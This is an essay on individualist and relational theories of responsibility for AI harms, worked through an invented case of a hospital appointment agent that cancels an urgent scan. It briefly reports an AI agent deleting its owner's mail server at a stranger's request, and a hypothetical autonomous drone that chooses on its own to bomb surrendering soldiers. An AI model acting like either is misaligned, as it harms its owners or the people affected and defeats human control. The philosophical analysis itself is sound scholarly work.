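# Relational and individualist accounts of agency in assigning responsibility for AI harms

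## What it means to be responsible for an AI harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, several parties have usually contributed. A developer built the model, a deployer put it into service, and a user gave it a task. Often none of them expected the harm or could have stopped it as it happened. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who is responsible, and some of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. *Individualist* accounts hold that a party's responsibility depends only on facts about that party, the outcome and the link between them, mainly what the party knew and controlled. *Relational* accounts hold that agency (the capacity to act) or responsibility depends in part on a party's relations to others, such as the person harmed, the community that does the blaming, or the other contributors.

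The two sides could disagree about the following invented case. A lab builds an AI model, and a hospital group deploys it as an appointment agent, a program that can change bookings by itself. A clerk tells the agent to clear a backlog. The agent mistakenly cancels an urgent scan as a duplicate, and the patient comes to harm. The lab, the hospital group and the clerk all followed accepted practice, but the case leaves open whether that practice was good enough.

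*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of live AI agents, records one that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner asked it to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical secretary agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Its pattern of declined meetings gradually cuts a student off from supervision, although no single refusal looks like a harm.

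### Four senses of "responsible"

Two people can keep arguing about who is responsible for the cancelled scan because they mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four senses of the word, adapted from a list by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the scan case, one such set contains the model's tendency to misread this sort of booking, the hospital group's decision to let the agent cancel appointments, the clerk's instruction, and the state of the booking system that day. Without any one of these, the others would not suffice. So the lab, the hospital group, the clerk and the agent are all causes, and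 the test does not rank them.

*Role responsibility* covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. The role itself may be unreasonable. Porter and colleagues want a role to be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support its holder has, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Expecting a person in a self-driving car to take over instantly is unreasonable because they can't do it with the support they have.

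*Legal liability* is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In negligence, the main basis for civil liability in common-law countries, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the duty's scope.

*Moral responsibility* has two parts, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Gary Watson. An outcome is *attributable* to someone who caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen it. To be *accountable* for it, and so deserve resentment or a demand for an apology, the person must also have failed to meet a moral duty or a general standard of care and respect.

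Being a cause of a harm is necessary but not sufficient for liability or moral responsibility. Hospitals have had trouble separating causation from responsibility. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs England's public health service, advising people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. Under the framework, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but is assumed to be unable to bear duties, liability or moral responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The framework also assumes that institutions can bear all three, and both assumptions are disputed.

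The senses also differ in timing. Role responsibility mostly concerns what somebody must do or prevent in the future, while liability and moral responsibility concern what somebody has already done. Baum and colleagues, following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, argue that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what they were bound to guard against before it. If that is right, responsibility for the cancelled scan depends partly on whose job it was to anticipate such cancellations.

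### Blame, answers and accounts

Inside backward-looking responsibility there are three further ideas that ordinary speech runs together.

- *Blameworthiness* is being a fitting target of blame because of some fault.
- *Answerability* is being open to a legitimate demand to explain, justify or make amends.
- *Accountability* is being subject to an arrangement in which others can demand an account and impose consequences.

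Authors do not agree on the labels. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something close to blameworthiness, while Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use it for a duty to explain one's reasons to others, which is nearer to answerability. They use "public accountability" for the duty of public agencies to explain themselves to a public forum.

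Much of the modern thinking about blame starts from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which focuses on the *reactive attitudes*, feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt through which people hold each other responsible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, these feelings respond to the attitude behind an act, so people react differently to an accidental injury than to the same injury caused out of contempt. The patient who missed the scan might well feel resentment, but then have trouble finding anyone to resent after learning how it came to be cancelled.

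A demand for an answer is easier to address, because the reply may be a good one. Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds of good reply. In a *justification*, the party denies any fault. The secretary agent's owner might show that the declined meetings mattered less than the work they made room for. In an *excuse*, the party admits that something was wrong but denies that blame is fair, for instance because the owner could not have been expected to know about the gap in her instructions. Either reply blocks the step from answerability to blame. Some philosophers hold that a party can owe an answer even when it did nothing wrong, but this is a substantive theory that goes well beyond the definition.

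### The control and epistemic conditions

On most accounts of blame, a party is responsible only if it had enough control over what happened (the *control condition*) and knew, or should have known, what it was doing (the *epistemic condition*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually treat each condition as necessary for responsibility and the two together as sufficient.

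In the entry's example, John presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems blameless. But if there was a warning sign above the button and he never read it, his ignorance may itself be his fault, and most philosophers think culpable ignorance does not excuse a person, or excuses them only partly.

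Accounts also differ on how specific the foresight has to be. Some require John to have had in mind the specific kind of injury that occurred, while others require only that he believed somebody might get hurt. This difference matters a great deal for AI. Perhaps nobody at the lab or the hospital group could have foreseen that the agent would mistake this urgent scan for a duplicate, but it is far easier to foresee that the agent would sooner or later cancel an appointment somebody needed. The epistemic condition may fail under the first description of the harm and hold under the second, and the facts of the case do not determine which description is right.

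### Matthias's responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone seemingly ought to be responsible, though no one meets the conditions for responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term.

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. Control here includes knowledge: they must know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among alternatives.
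2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who runs it as specified is responsible for the results. When the machine departs from its specification, responsibility goes back to the manufacturer. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your doing; if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's.
3. A learning machine has no such fixed specification. Its behaviour changes with what it encounters in use. If it runs on a neural network, its designers cannot read off what it has learned and can only test it and watch.
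4. Some of its errors are not manufacturing flaws. A machine that learns by trial and error while in operation has to make mistakes, so the rule in step 2 cannot pass them back to the manufacturer.
5. The operator cannot catch the errors either. The machine may have better information than its operator or work too fast, or it may be in use precisely because no human expert is available.
6. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible for them.

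Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do their jobs. In one of his examples, an elevator adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory.

Matthias accepts that some losses have no culprit. He also describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. He thinks that nobody is responsible for this and that society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common in places where people depend on being able to hold someone responsible.

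Steps 3 and 4 depend on machines that keep learning in use, but the hospital's appointment agent may not be learning anything as it works through the backlog. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that concern has since shifted from learning towards the opacity, complexity and unpredictability of AI systems in general. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents on the ground that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. That premise is weaker than the one Matthias needs, because nobody has complete control over a car or a dog either, and people are still held responsible for both. Responsibility depends on whether anyone had *enough* control, and replies to Matthias tend to depend on how much is enough.

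### The problem of many hands

The *problem of many hands* is an older difficulty that often gets confused with this one. It is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, where he wrote that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

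Responsibility for a harm can be hard to assign even when no machine learning, or any computer, is involved. The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation treatment machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface, and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, so the entry concludes only that it is hard to say who should answer for the harm, not that nobody was responsible.

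*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes the difficulty of working out who is responsible from a responsibility gap, in which no one is. Its example of the first is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. Several people were responsible for that disaster, but it is hard to find out who was responsible for what, and how much. If Matthias is right, a responsibility gap could arise even when one person builds, deploys and uses a learning machine alone, with no one else to share the responsibility.

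Some accounts separate the problem of many hands from the responsibility gap less sharply. Ibo van de Poel and co-authors, in a definition quoted in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), limit the problem of many hands to situations where it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible but none of its members. On that definition, many hands already involves a kind of gap. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) credit Philip Pettit with a separate name for this situation, the problem of "no hands", and think people are too quick to conclude that a case involves either problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machine learning did, and that AI adds new versions and a new technical opacity. The scan case could involve both many hands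 and a responsibility gap, because three parties contributed and the thing they jointly set going did something none of them chose.

### Where the two sides part

Porter and colleagues build their framework on the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which includes who acted and what happened but not the person it happened to. They acknowledge that responsibility *to* others stays implicit, for instance in the duty of care that one party owes another.

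In the case of the cancelled scan, an individualist considers the lab, the hospital group and the clerk separately, and asks what each caused, what each knew or should have known, and what each could have done about it. The individualist may find one party responsible, several, or none. Thompson takes this approach to the problem of many hands. He rejects answers that assign responsibility by rank or blame the group as a whole, and prefers personal responsibility, based on what an official caused and willed. Individualists defend this approach as fair, because nobody should be blamed for what other people did or for what nobody could have known.

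For a relational theorist, this procedure leaves out some of the facts that determine who is responsible. The hospital group had taken this patient into its care, and the patient can make demands of it that a passer-by cannot. The lab and the hospital group had also divided a piece of work between them. Individualists count such facts only insofar as they change what a party knew, controlled or had a duty to do. The main disagreement is over whether these relationships affect responsibility in any other way.

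"Relational" also covers three different claims, which need different arguments.

The first claim is about what selves are. In its *causal* form, the claim is that other people shape a person's capacities through upbringing, training or the workplace. Individualists can accept this without changing their view. In its *constitutive* form, the claim is that relations are part of what a self or its agency is, which is harder to reconcile with assessing each party separately.

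The second claim concerns what it is to hold someone responsible. On Watson's reading of Strawson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, being responsible makes sense only within the practice of making demands on each other and resenting it when others flout them. On this reading, the practice comes first, rather than being a response to discovering that someone is responsible.

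The third claim is about who shares in an action. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) borrows the idea of a *composition* from the sociologist Bruno Latour. A composition is an action with no single author, because each contributor's goal turns into the next one's and the result belongs to the whole chain. When a trained model declines a request, the refusal draws on its training data, people's rankings of its answers and the written principles its developer gave it. No one contributor could have produced the refusal alone. The cancellation of the scan might also be a composition.

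Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, a person who thinks that selves are fully separate may still hold that blame is entirely a social practice. And the lab, the hospital group and the clerk could have jointly authored the cancellation without having relational selves, or even sharing the blame.

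## The individualist view: responsibility follows each person's control and knowledge

The control and epistemic conditions go back to Book III of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle held that people deserve praise and blame for what they do voluntarily, and that force and ignorance can each make an act involuntary. An act is forced when its origin lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it, as when a wind carries somebody off. Ignorance means not knowing the particulars of the act, such as what one is holding or whom one is about to hit. One of his examples is a man who set off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. Ignorance does not excuse a man who is drunk, however, because he could have stayed sober, and some lawmakers doubled the penalty in such cases. Much of the individualist debate about AI is over how far this exception extends.

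The best-known modern version of the control condition is *guidance control*, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In one of their examples, a learner in a car with dual controls turns right. The instructor also wants the car to go right, and would have made it go right if the learner had tried to steer elsewhere. The learner could not have made the car go elsewhere, so she lacks *regulative control*, which includes the power to bring about an alternative. But she did steer the car herself, and Fischer and Ravizza think this is enough for responsibility.

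Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that produces the act must be the agent's own, which means roughly that she sees herself as someone whose choices affect the world and who is a fair target of the reactive attitudes. Second, the process must be moderately responsive to reasons. She has to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and there must be some good reason to do otherwise that she would act on. A person under hypnosis fails this test. The account was partly a response to the problem that determinism poses for free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if causal determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future, which is a problem for anyone who thinks responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, responsibility does not require that ability. A lab therefore cannot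 excuse releasing a dangerous model just by showing that a competitor would have released the same thing a week later.

### Kaiserman's principle of Individualism

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman defines *Individualism* as the principle that, for any agent A and outcome o, A's degree of responsibility for o is "fully grounded in facts about A, o and the relations between them". These facts are what make A responsible to that degree, so a complete explanation of A's responsibility need not mention anybody else. Someone could reject this principle but still accept both the control and the epistemic condition, which the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) calls the received view, because they might think that facts about other people matter too.

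Other people can still cause the facts that determine a person's responsibility. Suppose B slips A a drug that sets off violent outbursts, and A injures someone. A is not responsible because A lacked control, even though B caused that lack of control. The principle rules out the idea that A becomes less responsible *merely because* B is responsible too, or that responsibility can pass from one person to another. If B's act was also needed to produce the harm, A may have contributed less to it, but that is a fact about A's own link to the outcome. The principle also makes some social facts irrelevant. Kaiserman imagines a man who kills to further the aims of a terrorist organisation, without knowing that the organisation has just expelled him. He is exactly as responsible as he would have been as a member, since he acts with the same intention and in the same way.

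Individualism allows for many responsible people. Ten people could each be responsible for the same harm, each because of facts about that person. Critics sometimes attack a simpler view that requires a single responsible subject. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about human-swarm teams in crisis management, describes the traditional picture as a chain from intention to decision to act to consequence, which leads back to a single deliberating subject. On its account, AI breaks this chain by spreading agency over design, data, training, testing and use. For an individualist, having many decision-makers creates a responsibility gap only if every one of them individually fails the control or the epistemic condition.

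### Why individualists hold the view

The main reason for tying responsibility to control and knowledge is fairness. Blame is a burden and often leads to worse ones, so it seems wrong to put it on someone who could not have avoided or foreseen the harm.

Individualism also explains why excuses work. Once people learn that John mistook the treadmill's button for a light switch, they usually stop blaming him, no matter how badly Mary was hurt. If John's blameworthiness also depended on how much Mary's friends needed a culprit, he could be to blame even with a perfect excuse.

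John Rawls made a related point about the separateness of persons, objecting that utilitarians let other people's gains cancel out one person's loss. The same objection applies to blame. Having someone to resent after a disaster may comfort many people, but their comfort is no reason to subject a blameless technician to that resentment.

Individualists can also appeal to incentives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that responsibility match a person's ability and authority to control an outcome. After an incident, organisations often blame the engineer who approved the action or happened to be on call. If that engineer could not have prevented the failure, blaming her does nothing to prevent the next one. This is good advice for managers, but incentives support the individualist view less than fairness does. Harsh blame for harms beyond a person's control might also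 make people more careful, and anyone who cared only about incentives would then have to recommend such blame.

### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

Individualists agree on the test but disagree about what it implies for AI. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it mistook its target. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to put on trial.

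Sparrow begins with the programmers. Blaming them is fair if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

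The next candidate is the commanding officer, whom the armed forces prefer. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. Blaming the officer becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

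The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires it to suffer in a way that would move us. We would have to feel that punishing an innocent machine seriously wronged it. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* similarly concludes that present systems cannot be responsible, because nothing can be responsible unless other people's moral reactions can affect it.

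Sparrow compares these weapons with child soldiers, who are autonomous enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do. He concludes that sending such machines to war is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. This conclusion also assumes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. Sparrow defends that assumption partly by saying that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A relational theorist could agree, although Sparrow's argument against holding each candidate responsible is individualist.

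*The AI Criminal Mastermind* adds that the user's prompt is only one of many influences on what today's AI agents do. Others include the system prompt (standing instructions that come with the product), the model's own output, the tools the agents call and any other agents they encounter.

The weakest step in Sparrow's argument concerns the officer. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, so his conclusion applies only to machines that choose in some fuller sense. He says the nature of this sense "must remain somewhat mysterious". An appointment agent that misreads a booking seems more like a shell that misses its target than a child soldier, but an agent that works out for itself how to reach a goal is harder to classify.

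### Tracing responsibility back to the release

Other individualists deny there is a gap. They trace responsibility to an earlier choice, such as the decision to release or deploy a system whose behaviour nobody could fully predict. Philosophers call this *tracing*, and it extends Aristotle's point about drunkenness. A drunk driver may have no control when he crashes, but he had control when he started drinking. A doctor who skips compulsory training on a dangerous drug can be responsible for an injury she could not have foreseen when she gave the injection.

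Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives a precise account of what a commander controls. On his definition of *robust tracking control*, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the person can give such that:

- if the person gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the person did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

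In Himmelreich's example, a commander sends out a drone that wrongly identifies surrendering soldiers as legitimate targets and bombs them. She does not control this particular bombing, because in some similar situations the same order would not have led to it. But she does control whether anyone faces the *risk* of such a bombing, because the risk exists if she sends the drone and not if she keeps it on the ground. Himmelreich argues that this is enough control to partly ground her responsibility. He sets aside the epistemic condition.

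Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that current AI systems are agents in the thin sense that they have goals and act on representations of the world. Dogs are agents in this sense too, and people who use a dog to do something can be responsible for what it does. Köhler thinks that using an AI system under supervision is no different in principle. He is replying to Sven Nyholm, who compares people and their AI systems to partners in a joint action. Köhler denies that such systems have the capacities needed to act *together* with anyone.

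In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) lists the philosophers Tigard and Königs among those who deny that a responsibility gap exists, and describes a case that makes responsibility look harder to trace. A worker presses the start button in a fully automated car factory. A part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around a makeshift component instead of halting. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they only executed a program that allowed them to adapt. But he also thinks it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible for a harmful result the worker could neither foresee nor control. A better candidate is whoever chose to build a factory that could substitute makeshift parts, if that person could have expected those parts to fail.

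How much that person must have foreseen depends on how broadly one describes the harm, as with the epistemic condition in general. One sensible way to choose a description is to look at precautions. If a reasonable precaution against wrongly cancelled appointments would also have saved this appointment, the person needed only to have foreseen that appointments might be wrongly cancelled.

In the military debate, Nathan Wood argues that setting limits in advance on where a weapon operates and what it may target can preserve clear lines of responsibility, even if no human watches it select a target. Seumas Miller similarly argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out their use under some restricted conditions. If they are right, responsibility can be traced to the choice of limits as well as the choice to deploy the weapon.

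Tracing is harder when refusing to deploy would lead to more deaths. Himmelreich restricts his claim to cases where deploying the system carries a risk of harm and not deploying it doesn't. Hospitals often risk harm either way. Suppose overworked clerks would miss ten urgent scans a year and the appointment agent would miss two. Some patients will miss a scan whatever the hospital group does, so on Himmelreich's definition the group does not control whether some patients miss scans.

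The individualist can say that this sort of control is not necessary. *The Inevitable* defends the view that people can be responsible even for some states of affairs that were inevitable for them, and guidance control fits that view well. But someone can be responsible without being blameworthy. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of a hundred is responsible for that death, and most people would praise the decision. If the agent really was the safest option, the hospital group may be responsible for the two missed scans in the same way, and tracing would then lead to a responsible party whom no one has reason to resent.

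Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility there is under the leading theories and how much there should be according to "robust intuitions". An individualist can question the intuition that there is a gap in this case. Perhaps people want a culprit for the two missed scans only because they never see the eight that the agent saved. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent. They prefer to talk about gaps in control.

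Some individualists accept that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does and see little wrong with it. Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, argues that moral responsibility depends only on factors internal to the agent. Consequences are irrelevant, and what an AI system does is at best a consequence of what people did. On this view, the responsibility gap is real, but it also exists for older technologies and does not make punishment or a duty to make reparations unjust. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, similarly argues that blameworthiness is independent of a person's causal relations to outcomes. If two hospitals deploy the same AI agent with the same carelessness and harm happens to result at only one, they are equally to blame. This treats the hospitals consistently, but the patient who missed the scan may find it an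 odd answer to the question of who is responsible for the missed scan.

### Allocating by control and benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes that when no one seems to be responsible, responsibility should go primarily to people who intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control" while expecting to benefit personally. Prerequisite control is the earlier control that caused the present situation to be uncontrolled. Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap includes at least one person who meets these conditions.

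The requirement of prerequisite control is close to tracing. The benefit requirement is new. It has some appeal because it seems fair that people who take risks for their own gain should bear the losses, but it is hard to see why benefit should affect blame. A charity that carelessly deploys a dangerous system for no gain seems as blameworthy as a firm that does it for money. The charity's case might also leave a gap in which nobody meets both conditions. The rule makes more sense as a way to decide who should pay or answer for a harm than as an account of who was already responsible for it.

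### The verdict on the cancelled scan

For the cancelled scan, an individualist would assess the lab, the hospital group, the clerk and the agent one at a time. (If companies cannot be responsible, the same questions apply to the managers who made the decisions.)

The clerk gave the instruction that set off the cancellation but did not choose the agent or decide what it could do. The clerk is not to blame unless someone had warned them about false duplicates, or checking the cancellations was part of their job and they had time to do it.

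The lab's responsibility depends on what it knew and what it told the hospital group. If its tests showed that the model often mistook follow-up scans for duplicates and the lab did not disclose this, the lab is responsible. If it disclosed the problem clearly, Sparrow's point about warnings applies and responsibility falls on whoever deployed the agent anyway. A vague statement that the model may make mistakes should not count as disclosure, because the hospital group could not have used it to protect anyone.

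The hospital group is most likely to be responsible. It chose to let the agent cancel appointments, and it could foresee that the agent would eventually cancel one that somebody needed. The backlog was a good reason to deploy the agent, but not to let it cancel urgent scans on its own if the group could have required a person to confirm those cancellations. If that precaution was affordable and the group never considered it, the group is to blame, even if most hospitals would have done the same. If the group took every reasonable precaution and the agent made fewer errors than the clerks had, an individualist would conclude that nobody is to blame for the patient's misfortune.

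The agent is only a cause of the harm. In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia argues that Fischer and Ravizza's theory contains two conditions that only persons can properly satisfy. Responsiveness to reasons may be the easier of the two parts of guidance control for a machine to imitate. An appointment agent might keep a booking when someone tells it that the scan is urgent, but that does not show that it regards itself as a fair target of resentment.

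## The relational self: whether people act as separate individuals

Individualists assess each contributor to a harm separately, but relational theorists question whether people are separate enough for this. Most relational theories of the self are about *autonomy*, which means acting on motives and values that are one's own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains, early feminist writers distrusted the concept because it seemed to presuppose an "atomistic" person, self-sufficient and unaffected by social ties. Later writers wanted to keep it, partly because they needed it to explain what oppression does to people. They tried to describe a kind of autonomy that people who depend on each other can have.

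### Causal and constitutive claims

In *Relational Autonomy* (2000), the collection that did most to establish the field, editors Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar wrote that relational theories share the conviction that "persons are socially embedded" and form their identities within social relationships. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, points out that most current theories of autonomy fit this description, so it no longer distinguishes them; they differ over the role relationships play.

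The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky gave a standard example of the causal claim, that relationships enable people to become autonomous. She asked in 1989 what enables people to be autonomous, and answered that it is "not isolation, but relationships", with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones. *A Relational Approach to Law and Its Core Concepts* (Nedelsky 2021) treats relationships as central to all human beings, not just women. Individualists can accept the causal claim because, once a teacher has trained a student to weigh evidence, one can describe the student's ability without mentioning the teacher.

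On Marina Oshana's constitutive account, autonomy requires actual power over the main matters of one's life. One of her examples is the philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She may have thought this over and be content, but Oshana still denies that she is autonomous, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Other people can remove or restore this power without changing anything in the person's mind. For example, a mentally competent prisoner becomes autonomous on his release, even if he would rather go back.

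Oshana's claim is only about autonomy. The Deferential Wife's standing depends on her husband, but that doesn't make her decisions his or make the two of them a single agent.

*Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility* (2018), which Oshana edited with Mackenzie and Katrina Hutchison, extends the discussion to responsibility. One contributor, Manuel Vargas, argues that people's ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them depends partly on their surroundings, which he calls a moral ecology. Stoljar asks in her essay whether answerability is a condition of autonomy, of moral responsibility, or of both. The question matters because, as Baumann notes, someone may have all the autonomy that moral responsibility requires and still fall short of autonomy as an ideal for living. The Deferential Wife, for example, could be fully to blame for a cruel remark to a neighbour.

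### Ubuntu personhood and Confucian roles

Two other traditions arrived at relational views of the person independently. In *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024) acknowledge that Ubuntu, a family of southern African ideas about humanity and community, included such a view before Mackenzie and Stoljar developed theirs.

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the best-known statement of the relational view in 1984. He held that in traditional African thought the community defines a person as a person, whereas Western philosophers usually define a person by some feature of the individual, such as reason or memory. On his account, a newborn is human but not yet a person in the full sense. People become persons over time by taking on and meeting obligations to others, and they can do this well or badly, or fail at it. The Ghanaian philosopher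 Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti went too far, because people also have capacities for reason and choice that let them criticise the community that raised them.

Thaddeus Metz draws a general moral theory from the same tradition. He defines a communal relationship as one in which people think of themselves as a "we" and coordinate what they do, and also help one another for each other's sake. On his theory, an act is wrong if it fails to respect people's capacity for such relationships. Because the theory is about what matters morally, someone could accept it and still think of selves as quite separate.

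Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont find a more radical view in the early Confucian texts. On their reading, people live the roles of daughter, teacher or neighbour rather than playing them as an actor plays Hamlet. No self remains once the roles are taken away. Ethics then consists in living one's roles well towards particular people.

Roles can also conflict with answering to outsiders. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep, and Confucius replies that among his people fathers and sons cover for each other. An employee who thought of her firm as a family might conclude that she should hide its wrongdoing. But the *Classic of Family Reverence*, which Rosemont and Ames translated, requires a son to protest when his father is about to do wrong, and a minister to protest to his ruler, so obedience alone does not fulfil either role.

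These relational accounts dilute responsibility very little. In Menkiti's account, people earn their standing as persons by meeting obligations, and Confucian roles assign duties to particular people. The view that relations make up the whole self is also the most exact about what each person owes and to whom.

### Applications to AI

Moffat (2023), in *Relational Approaches to Autonomous Systems Ethics*, applies the feminist critique to machines. He argues that autonomous systems keep running only because people constantly monitor, modify and update them and everything they are connected to, even though engineers tend to call a system autonomous to the extent that it runs without human interference. He prefers to see such systems as "interdependent, entangled constellations" of materials, labour, companies and political interests, and expects this view to have far-reaching consequences for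 an ethics that holds only individuals accountable.

Moffat does not say who should be accountable instead. He concedes that the approach may make "too much mess" by "connecting everything to everything", and mentions the researcher Kate Crawford, who tried to map the relations behind one Amazon Echo speaker and found it far more complicated than she had expected. A similar map of the cancelled scan would include the miners who dug up the metals in the hospital's computers. They contributed to the agent's existence, but the patient has no complaint against them, and the reason cannot be found from the map alone.

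Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) get closer to an answer in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, which examines networks of people and AI systems working towards a goal. The result may come from interactions that no one can trace to a single member. Blaming individuals often seems unfair in such cases, but blaming the group is no easier because most theories of collective responsibility require the members to know they belong to the group, to intend the outcome as a group, and to contribute to it. In the scan case, the lab, the hospital group and the clerk all contributed, but they never intended the cancellation together.

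Lyreskog and colleagues propose to build the person who is owed something into the definition of responsibility:

- P is responsible to Q for a past action X if it is fitting for Q to hold P responsible for X.
- P is responsible to Q for bringing about X in the future if P owes it to Q to see to it that X.

This specifies to whom the actor is responsible, which "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" leaves out. But the first definition depends on the word "fitting", and an individualist can reply that it is fitting for the patient to blame the hospital group only if the group had enough control and knowledge. The definition adds a person to whom an actor is responsible, but it does not make any additional actor responsible.

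The framework also puts duties about the future ahead of blame for the past. Lyreskog and colleagues argue that duties do more than blame to build relationships, and that people usually analyse networks to improve them. These are good reasons for a hospital to spend its next meeting on fixing the booking system, but someone could still deserve blame for the last failure.

Naoe (2025), in *Transformation of the Concept of Responsibility in Human-Artifacts Networks*, accepts that networks of humans and artefacts create a responsibility gap, and proposes that responsibility be "unevenly distributed across the network" and that it be distributed by role. The second proposal is more useful because an uneven distribution needs a standard for deciding who gets the larger share, and roles can supply one.

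### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, go further than the others and deny that agency is a property of an individual. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people attribute to each other, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings. Some languages mark these attributions in their grammar. Their speakers put a different ending on "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". Timaite and Castelle think that if agency is an attribution, it makes no sense to say that AI models have more and more of it.

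Timaite and Castelle borrow a two-part analysis of agency from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who study agency distributed over several people and things. *Flexibility* covers control over behaviour, the ability to compose it for a purpose, and the ability to anticipate how others will react. *Accountability* covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle then check six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six include control and composition, but only one, by the multi-agent systems researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes anticipation or any element of accountability.

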